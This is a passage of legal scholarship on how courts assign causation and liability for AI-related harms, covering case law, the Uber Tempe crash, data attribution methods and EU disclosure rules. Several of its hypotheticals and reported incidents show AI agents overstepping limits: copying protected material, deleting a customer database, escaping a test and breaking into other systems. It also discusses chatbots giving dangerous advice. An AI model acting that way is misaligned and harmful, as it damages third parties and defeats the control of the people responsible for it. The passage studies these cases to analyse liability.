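English criminal law gives more weight than tort law to the free choice of someone who acts later. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a dealer prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the dealer's manslaughter conviction because the man, an informed adult, had freely chosen to inject himself. It did not matter that the dealer could easily have foreseen the injection. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot gives an informed adult dangerous instructions and the adult freely follows them and dies,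 the developer has not caused the death.

A choice made under pressure may not break the chain of causation. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a teenage girl as a shield while shooting at police, who fired back and killed her. He was still guilty of manslaughter because the officers were defending themselves. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar approach in *Commonwealth v Carter* (2019). Michelle Carter, then 17, had urged her boyfriend to kill himself, and when he abandoned the attempt she told him to go back. The court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, accepting that her pressure had overcome his will.

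The *Carter* decision is an obvious comparison for the chatbot suicides, and prosecutors might be able to use it to answer the argument that the victim chose to die. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do. If a chatbot sent the same messages, prosecutors would still have to identify a person or company with a guilty state of mind, and the developer's staff may have known nothing about the conversation until after the death.

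### Guilt for an act that someone else performed

Criminal law has long held people liable for crimes in which they did not perform the final act, for example through the doctrine of innocent agency. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder because the child was only an innocent means of carrying out her plan.

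*Operational Agency* describes an AI system as the quintessential innocent agent because it can act but cannot have a guilty mind. The comparison works well for someone who deliberately tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers, though it may be unnecessary because a court could treat the agent as a tool, like a crowbar. Innocent agency is much less useful against a careless developer, who had no criminal plan for the system to carry out.

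For complicity, or helping someone else commit a crime, causation is easier to prove than usual, but the required state of mind is harder to prove. In *State v Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge learned that his relatives were pursuing a man to kill him, and told a telegraph operator not to deliver a telegram warning the man. The Alabama Supreme Court said that the judge's help could make him an accomplice even if the man would have died without it. But under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice must generally have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. A developer that merely suspects some customers are fraudsters does not usually have that purpose. There must also be a human or corporate offender to help, since an AI system cannot commit a crime.

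Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. This may help prosecutors when one engineer knows about a fault and another knows that hospitals are relying on the faulty feature. It is less clear that minor carelessness by several employees can be added up to make one gross failure.

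Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 is better suited to organisational failures. It applies if the way an organisation manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in that breach. The prosecution does not have to identify an individual who is guilty of manslaughter.

When no one intended harm, the most likely charge is criminal negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, but the defendant need not have noticed the risk. Recklessness requires conscious disregard of the risk. A developer who forgets a test might be negligent, while one who reads a failed test report and releases the product anyway may be reckless.

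It is often easier to prove what a company did after an accident than its responsibility for the accident itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Operational Agency* notes that Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal penalty for the report rather than the injury.

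### How much help a general-purpose service can give

Developers of general-purpose models provide some help to nearly every user, including criminals. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case that drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. After a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms, failed to remove enough of its content, and ran algorithms that recommended that content to users.

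The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong, and knowing that bad people use a service and failing to stop them is ordinarily not enough. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what it was. The plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack.

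The Court considered knowledge and assistance together, so a weaker connection between the help and the attack requires stronger evidence of culpable participation. It also recognised that supplying a routine product can be aiding if the product is dangerous enough or the supplier provides it in an unusual way. It cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could need.

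A chatbot company would probably find it harder than a social media company to deny assisting a crime, because a chatbot composes an answer to a particular request. The claimants in the Florida State University lawsuits allege that some answers concerned the attack itself. But they would still have difficulty proving knowledge. A company does not consciously participate in a crime merely because its software processed the criminal's messages. The argument would be much stronger if employees had read an alert about a specific plan and deliberately left the account open.

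### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms.

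The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, should have been watching the road, but investigators found she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

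The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers, and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A safety board's "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt, and it can emphasize the last human failure more than a court would.

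Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so no criminal court decided who caused Herzberg's death.

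*Operational Agency* infers that the prosecutors in effect treated the driving software as incapable of criminal intent. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they did not charge Uber, since they could have based a case on the negligence of its human managers. A simpler explanation is that Vasquez was much easier to prosecute, because her lapse was on video while Uber's failures were spread across many decisions and people. Charging only her also fits the wider tendency to blame the human closest to the accident.

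### One offender's share of a harm caused by thousands

Criminal courts sometimes have to quantify one person's contribution to a harm when they order an offender to pay the victim restitution. A difficult American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in court as "Amy". Thousands of other people had possessed images of her. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for lost income and future treatment, and the statute required offenders to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses".

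Paroline was not a but-for cause of any identifiable part of that sum. Amy did not know who he was, and her losses would probably have been the same without him. The trial court therefore awarded nothing, while the appeals court held him liable for the full sum. The Supreme Court rejected both results, five to four.

Justice Kennedy, for the majority, accepted that leaving a victim without compensation because too many people had harmed her would defeat the statute's purpose. But he thought it excessive to make one possessor pay for the acts of thousands of strangers, especially if the possessor had no workable way to recover money from them. He told trial courts to set an amount that reflects the offender's relative role in causing the victim's losses. They can consider how many offenders contributed, how many are likely to face conviction, how many images the defendant had, and whether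 he copied, distributed or helped to produce them. Kennedy declined to supply a formula, but said the award should be neither severe nor merely nominal.

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, replied that any figure would be arbitrary. The government had to prove how much loss resulted from Paroline's own crime, which was impossible. Other courts that awarded Amy less than her full losses had ordered offenders to pay anything from $50 to $530,000. If Paroline's share was one in 71,000, as Amy's lawyers had estimated, he would owe $47. Roberts wanted Congress to rewrite the statute.

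Justice Sotomayor would have ordered Paroline to pay the full amount, because the statute used the word "full" and tort law traditionally makes each intentional wrongdoer liable for all of an indivisible injury. She proposed instalments to reduce the unfairness. A wealthy offender might pay about $56,000 a year, Amy's estimated annual loss, and benefit as other offenders paid their share.

Roberts has the better argument about precision, since the majority's factors could justify a wide range of awards. But his approach would give a victim less protection as the number of offenders grew. Sotomayor's approach avoids that result, but much would depend on which offender is caught and has money.

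The *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018* kept Kennedy's test but limited its effect. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2259*, as amended, a court first determines the victim's full losses from the trade in the images, then the offender's relative role in causing them. It must order the offender to pay at least $3,000. About 1,130 minimum payments would cover $3.4 million. Victims can instead receive a one-time payment of $35,000, and people who produce the images must pay the full losses, according to the Office of Senator Tillis' *Tillis Co-Sponsored Legislation Assisting Child Pornography Victims Signed Into Law* (2018). Congress also recorded its support for an "aggregate causation standard", according to a note printed with *18 U.S.C. § 2259A*.

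*Paroline* is a useful example of a court accepting that someone contributed to a harm without making that person pay for all of it. Its test applies only after a conviction, so it does not make a small contributor to an AI accident guilty of anything. The minimum payment would be harder to justify for careless labellers, who have not committed a crime, than for people who knowingly possessed these images.

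### The operational agency proposal

*Operational Agency* (February 2026) proposes a way to trace an AI system's behaviour to people and companies in criminal and civil cases. Mukherjee and Chang argue that autonomous systems obscure the intention and foresight that the law depends on. They oppose making AI a legal person because companies could then shift blame onto something that cannot go to prison and may have no money. They propose that courts use a system's features as evidence about the people who designed and used it.

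The inputs are records that lawyers can demand in litigation, such as design documents, test reports and system logs. The goal that the developer built into the system is evidence of intent. The system's own predictions and warnings are evidence of what the developer or deployer could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful the developer was. A court or expert then builds a graph:

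1. Draw a point for each person, company and AI system involved.
2. Connect them with arrows that show who or what influenced whom, and label each arrow with the conduct, such as a prompt or a design choice.
3. Rate each arrow heavy, moderate or light, using the evidence of intent, foresight and care.
4. Follow the heavier arrows back to people and companies, and apply the existing law to them.

In the main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer had prioritized fast data collection over legal compliance, ignored warnings in its tests and logs, and installed only a weak filter, the map of the evidence would show a heavy arrow for the developer and a light one for the user. If the user had instead told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.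 The map does not give percentages or a verdict.

This would be a useful checklist for deciding which records to request. The ratings are less convincing because they are meant to measure how much each link contributed to the harm, but they rest mostly on evidence of fault. A small slip can be decisive in an accident to which an outrageous decision made no difference. The proposal also has no rule for combining strong evidence of foresight with weak evidence of intent, so two experts could rate the same link differently.

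The proposal attributes too much knowledge to developers for some crimes. It would treat a developer as knowing about risks that its system had flagged, and perhaps risks described in its training data. A language model's training data describes almost every danger, so counting it could make nearly any harm foreseeable. Even a specific warning in an unread log is better evidence of negligence than of the conscious participation that *Taamneh* requires. Developers might also respond by recording fewer warnings, although the proposal would count a failure to test as a lack of care.

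Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that some unexpected behaviour may not be traceable to a design choice. They also expect difficulty on platforms where thousands of agents influence one another, and suggest adding the platform's operator to the graph. Dataset builders would also need to be added, since the proposal divides responsibility only among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users.

### Criminal charges in the triage example

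Suppose the triage patient had died. As before, only the clinician's failure to read the chart passes the but-for test. *Burrage* left open whether a fault that was sufficient alone could also count as a cause, but none of the other three faults was sufficient alone. A state that accepts contributing causes might find that all four parties caused the death, but the prosecution would still have to prove that each was at least criminally negligent.

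The clinician might well escape conviction too. In *R v Rose* (2017), an English optometrist failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of a dangerous condition, and the boy died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because a serious and obvious risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by examining the images properly. The triage clinician had not read the chart either. A conviction would be more likely if the patient had been visibly close to death.

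Suppose the developer had seen internal tests showing that the update lowered the scores of seriously ill patients, and released it anyway. The operational agency graph would give its arrow a heavy rating, and the developer might well have been reckless. But the update would still not be a but-for cause of the death, because the other faults were enough to prevent the alert. If the hospital had kept the recommended threshold, the update would have been a but-for cause, and the same recklessness could support a manslaughter charge.

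## Proving causation inside an opaque system

The triage example gave the facts, including the correct score and the effect of each fault. A real patient would know only that the hospital sent them home and that they then got much worse. They might not even know that an AI tool was involved.

### What the claimant must show and who holds the records

A claimant has to show what the system produced in this case and that a defect or somebody's carelessness led to that output. The claimant must then show that a different output would have changed what people did, and that this change would have prevented the injury. Lawyers can easily overlook whether people would have acted differently. If a hospital's staff had ignored an AI tool's alerts for months, one more alert would have made no difference.

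Several parties hold the evidence, and the claimant is rarely one of them.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, outputs and times | Deployer, or developer if the system runs on its servers | What the system produced |
| Prompts, settings and permissions | Deployer | Whether the deployer's choices affected the output |
| Model versions and release dates | Developer | Which version was running, and what an earlier one would have done |
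| Evaluation results | Developer | How often the system fails, and what the developer knew |
| Training data and labelling records | Dataset builder and developer | Whether faulty data affected the model |

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that companies make the claimant's position worse by running AI as closed systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and by using contracts that limit or shift liability in ways that obscure where a fault began.

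A model's opacity is a smaller obstacle to proving causation than getting access to the system. Even a developer often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular score, but causation in law rarely depends on that explanation. Doctors can establish that a drug works by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not, before anyone understands the mechanism. An expert with access to an AI system can likewise change something and see whether the output changes.

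### Running the system again

The simplest experiment is to rerun the logged version of the model on the logged input and check whether it can produce the logged output. This replay can reveal that the log is incomplete or false, but it cannot identify a cause, because the expert changes nothing between the two runs.

A replay costs little more than ordinary use of the system, provided that somebody has kept everything it needs. Besides the user's words, the expert needs the deployer's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the system looked up. The expert also needs the same version of the system, so a replay is impossible if the developer has deleted it.

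Replays can also introduce error. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that repeated runs can differ noticeably even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) lists hardware and software among the other factors, and notes that longer outputs vary more. Length matters because each additional word could differ. If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of differing, independently of the others, a 1,000-word answer has a 63 percent chance of differing somewhere.

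When a replay differs from the original output, an expert should look at the words on which the injury depended, because other differences may not matter to the claim. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to each possible next word on several kinds of processor. Run-to-run variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a chatbot told a patient to "rest" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.98, a replay should nearly always reproduce it. If the probability was 0.55, a single replay that produces different advice proves almost nothing, so the expert needs many runs.

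To test a cause, the expert has to change one component and keep the rest the same. They might restore the previous model version, delete an instruction or switch on a disabled filter. Removing a component, which engineers call ablation, measures its but-for effect. Each test requires another set of runs and, if no carefully built version of the component exists, the work of building one.

Redundancy is the main source of error, as it is with the but-for test itself. An expert who changed one thing at a time would clear all three upstream parties in the triage example, so the expert has to test combinations. Three suspected faults give eight combinations, four of which produce an alert, and ten suspected faults give 1,024. A new combination may also behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the claim, for instance because a deployer wrote its instructions to suit the newer model.

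Conversations pose a further problem, because an expert can rerun the model but not the person. A safer answer in the second week might have led the user to write something different in the third. In the chatbot suicide cases, experiments can show that a chatbot designed differently would have answered particular messages differently, but evidence of the effect on the user must still come from psychologists and witnesses.

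### Tracing an output back to the training data

A fault in the training data shapes the model before anyone uses it, so changing the prompt or the settings will not reveal its effect. The direct test is to retrain the model on different data. For a claim about mislabelling, the right comparison is a model trained on correct labels. Most technical studies instead leave the data out, which shows what would have happened if the dataset builder had supplied nothing.

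Each retraining run takes as much compute as the original training. That may be practical for a hospital's risk-scoring model, but seldom for a large language model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) treats retraining as the gold standard but rules out the thousands of runs needed to test training examples one by one.

The error is large too, because training involves chance. Two models trained on the same data can differ if they start from different random values or receive the data in a different order. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that the effect of removing a single example is so noisy that estimating it reliably may take an extremely large number of runs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, *RL-IF* (2026) found that noise almost hid the effect of one example,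 so it also tested removing 4,096 records at a time. An expert might therefore be able to measure the effect of a dataset builder's whole batch of labels, but could not detect the 0.01 points that one of its 1,200 labellers took off the triage score.

Data attribution tries to avoid retraining by estimating the effect of each training example mathematically. The best-known approach, the influence function, uses the formula

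influence = g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of a training example, which describes how much and in which direction that example pushes each of the model's internal numbers. The term g_test is the gradient of the disputed output, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. The result approximates how the output would change if the example had counted slightly more in training.

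Computing this used to be impractical for large models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients so that an expert can store them once and reuse them for many questions. They applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples from a late stage of its training. In a smaller test, scoring 1,000 outputs against 233,000 examples took 7 seconds, compared with 211 for an earlier method. Computational demands are becoming less of an objection, although the expert still needs the model and the data.

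Accuracy is the bigger worry. Researchers usually check it with the linear datamodeling score, as *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains. They train 100 models, each on a random half of the data. For each half, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the model's output. They then compare these predictions with the models' real outputs. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the models in the right order. *RL-IF* points out that this check assumes the effects of separate examples add up. They do not if two examples teach the same thing.

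Recent results give courts reason for caution:

- *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* found that every method it tested on an image classifier agreed better with retraining when there were fewer candidate examples. That favours claims about a small fine-tuning set over claims about a vast collection of web text.
- *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 examples that its scores ranked highest, at most 0.6 percent of the data, and retrained from scratch. Its choices affected the outputs more than those of rival methods did, but the test covered only four outputs.
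- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents were the source of each answer. When one document taught each fact, a standard method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources. When 50 documents taught it, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

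The last result is a form of overdetermination. If a model learns the same error from 50 documents, removing one of them changes very little. Yu and colleagues also added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, which reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

The paper attributes much of the failure to averaging. Only a few words in a document carry the relevant fact, and standard methods average their scores with those of all the other words. The success rate rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the method counted only the highest-scoring words and used a new formula that does not reduce the weight of words the model already predicts confidently. On a separate test that used actual retraining, the new formula improved results by up to 4.9 times. The gains are large, but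 a judge cannot tell from a relative improvement how often the scores are right.

American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by considering whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. On present evidence, a high attribution score is a good reason to inspect particular training records, but it is weak proof that those records caused an injury unless the expert confirms the link by retraining the model.

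### The EU's rules on disclosure and proof

All of these experiments require records that the defendants hold. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, addresses this problem for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An older AI tool may also come under the directive later, because an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

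Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it has. A developer may therefore have to organize its logs rather than deliver millions of unsorted entries. A defendant that needs the claimant's evidence can request disclosure too.

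Article 9 has two gaps that matter for AI. It leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the developer may not be able to get the hospital's logs under Article 9. It also covers only evidence that exists or that the defendant can compile from what it has, so a developer that never tested an update has no test report to disclose.

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

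- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include products that lack legally required logging.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

A separate presumption of causation applies if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, which the court judges mainly by similar cases. The Directive does not specify whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as established. If it does, the court could presume both the defect and the causal link against a developer that hides its records.

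When disclosure is not enough and technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10(4) requires the claimant to show only that the defect or the causal link, whichever is hard to prove, is likely. The European Union's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example of a complex causal link. The claimant does not have to explain which features of the system make proof difficult.

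Allowing claimants to prove only that something is likely helps them more in some countries than in others. German courts ordinarily require the judge to reach a firm conviction, so the lower standard is a real concession there. It may change little in Ireland, where civil courts already use the balance of probabilities.

The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions and dispute that the claimant faced excessive difficulties. Developers can therefore use the experiments above as readily as claimants can. For example, a developer could replay the patient's data through a version without the alleged defect and show that it gives the same result. Article 11 adds separate defences, such as proof that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it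 released the product, but not if the defect came from software updates under its control.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and many were late. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished, twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament planned its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay matters because a claimant cannot ordinarily enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until a state acts, its courts can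 only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make the "excessive difficulties" route easier to use, though the Directive generally bars states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. Belgium's government accepts that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing procedure.

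### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it doesn't help a claimant who sues a hospital in negligence for setting an alert threshold too high. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have given some help with such claims. It would have allowed a court to presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output or its absence caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence before a claim began.

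The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a wider effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act contains no rule on who must prove causation in a claim for damages.

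The demand to cover testing is a response to harm that occurs before commercial release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents involving AI agents, some of which concern such harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer whose agent escaped from a test might avoid liability. The Directive also compensates only natural persons, so a company whose systems the agent broke into could not claim under it.

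### When nobody can identify the source

Sometimes a claimant can prove that one of several parties caused the injury, but not which one. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the claimant at the same moment, and a pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable under what lawyers call alternative liability.

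Alternative liability would suit the example of the sales firm and the billing firm, whose badly configured agents both tried to delete a customer database, if no surviving log showed which agent acted first. Both firms were careless, one of them caused the loss, and the customer could sue both. Alternative liability would be much harder to justify if one firm had configured its agent properly, because the court in *Summers* shifted the burden of proving causation from an innocent claimant to two defendants who had both done wrong.

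The special English rule for mesothelioma that helped the claimant in *Sienkiewicz* comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The House of Lords created it because medical science could not establish which of several negligent employers' asbestos dust had caused a worker's cancer. Judges have kept the rule narrow. A claimant harmed by an AI system would have to explain why courts should treat missing logs like a limit of medical science, and that argument would be weak if the claimant could have obtained the logs through disclosure.

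Market-share liability goes further, because the claimant need not sue every possible culprit. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant developed tumours years after her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

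*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and deploy similar models, and because some injuries may appear only years later, for example after AI-assisted gene editing. The rule would also encourage companies to track their products, since good records let a company prove that its product was not involved. Lior acknowledges that courts have seldom applied the rule outside cases about the drug DES, largely because they require the products to be interchangeable. New York's highest court, for instance, refused to apply it to handguns in *Hamilton v Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical.

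The objection is more than a technicality. Every DES pill had the same formula and so carried about the same risk, which made a company's share of sales a fair estimate of its share of the injuries. Chatbots can be similar in design and still fail at very different rates. Suppose that three developers supply all the chatbots that might have given a user some dangerous advice:

| Developer | Share of use | Dangerous answers per 10,000 | Share of damages by market share | Share of the harm caused |
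|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 8 | 10% | 40% |

Under market-share liability, the safest developer would pay for twice its share of the harm and the most dangerous one for only a quarter of its share. A court could correct this by multiplying each developer's share of use by its measured failure rate, as in the last column. Experts could measure the rates by putting the same questions to each developer's model, if the versions from that time still exist. A second difference from DES would remain. All DES had the same defect, whereas developer A may have done everything reasonable and still have a failure rate above zero.

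Lior's proposal also addresses a rare problem, because in most AI cases the claimant can identify the company. A chatbot user usually knows which chatbot they used, and a patient can find out which tool the hospital bought. The dispute is about which component or whose mistake caused the harm. Market-share liability works best where AI products are interchangeable, as when dozens of companies host identical copies of the same openly available model and nobody knows whose copy gave the harmful answer. Even then, the claimant may do better to sue the developer of the defective model, if it supplied the model commercially and can pay damages.

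### Evidence that would settle the triage example

The hospital's log would show a score of 46 and a threshold of 60. An expert could then replay the patient's data on the deployed version and on the version before the update. Testing the effect of the labels would require retraining the model. Suppose the expert retrains each version many times on corrected labels, and this patient's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

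| Model tested | Patient's score | Alert at 60? | Alert at 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version | 46 | No | No |
| Version before the update | 58 | No | Yes |
| Deployed version, corrected labels | 58 on average | 34% of models | 95% of models |
| Version before the update, corrected labels | 70 on average | 98% of models | Nearly all |

With the hospital's threshold and the update in place, correcting the labels would have produced an alert in only 34 percent of the retrained models, so the dataset builder's fault still fails the but-for test on the balance of probabilities. Under the NESS test, the expert can leave the update out, and correct labels would then have restored the alert in 98 percent of the models, which is strong evidence that the dataset builder was a cause. Two replays are enough to show that the developer and the hospital were also causes. The version before the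 update would have triggered an alert at a threshold of 50 but not at 60, and the deployed version would not have triggered one at either threshold.

The patient must also prove that an alert would have led to treatment, and the best evidence is the hospital's records of earlier alerts. This is easy to prove if staff promptly examined 90 percent of the patients the tool flagged. If they examined only 40 percent, the claim against the dataset builder and the developer would probably fail, however good the evidence about the model.

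In an EU country that has implemented the new Directive, the patient would have a simpler case against the developer. Product liability concerns the defects of the whole tool, so the comparison is with a tool that has neither technical fault. Such a tool would have given this patient a score of about 70 and raised an alert even at the hospital's threshold of 60. The two faults therefore pass the but-for test together, as defects of one product, although neither passes it alone. When a product exists to prevent a harm, as a triage alert does, the Directive also treats its failure to prevent that harm as relevant to whether it is defective. If the developer had deleted the earlier version, the patient could rely on Article 10(4) and show only that the defect and the causal link were likely.

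## Formulas that give each contributor a number

An expert who has replayed and retrained the triage tool can show that all four parties caused the patient's injury, but the NESS test does not rank them. Computer scientists and economists have proposed formulas that rank contributors by giving each one a number. An expert can apply most of these formulas to a structural causal model, which describes an event precisely enough for a computer to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

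### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains these models with a forest fire. The model has variables for lightning, a match dropped by an arsonist, and the fire. Each equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An equation sets the fire variable from the other two. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the larger of their values. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it equals the smaller. Background conditions such as oxygen are fixed inputs.

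An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the arsonist, we set the match to 0 and recalculate. The equations run only from cause to effect, so setting the fire to 0 does not stop the lightning.

The triage example needs four equations:

- score = 70 − 12 × data − 12 × update
- threshold = 50 + 10 × setting
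- alert = 1 if the score is at least as high as the threshold, otherwise 0
- injury = 1 if alert = 0 and chart = 1, otherwise 0

The variables data, update, setting and chart equal 1 if the dataset builder, developer, hospital or clinician, respectively, is careless. The patient is injured in four of the 16 possible combinations, when the clinician leaves the chart unread and at least two of the other three parties are careless.

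### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this party's conduct decides the outcome. A party that is not a cause gets 0. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and gets 1.

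In the triage example, the clinician could have saved the patient by reading the chart, with nothing else changed, so k is 0 and the clinician gets 1. The dataset builder's labels become decisive after one other change, such as a repaired update, so k is 1 and the dataset builder gets 1/2. The developer and the hospital each get 1/2 for the same reason.

A party's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If every marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

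If the triage clinician believed that 1 in 200 patients without an alert was seriously ill, the degree of blame for leaving the chart unread is only 0.005. The patient's lawyer would reply that the clinician should have read the chart and would then have known about the danger, which brings the degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar dispute about a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. Their formula works with either set of beliefs, so the lawyers still have to argue about which set the court should use.

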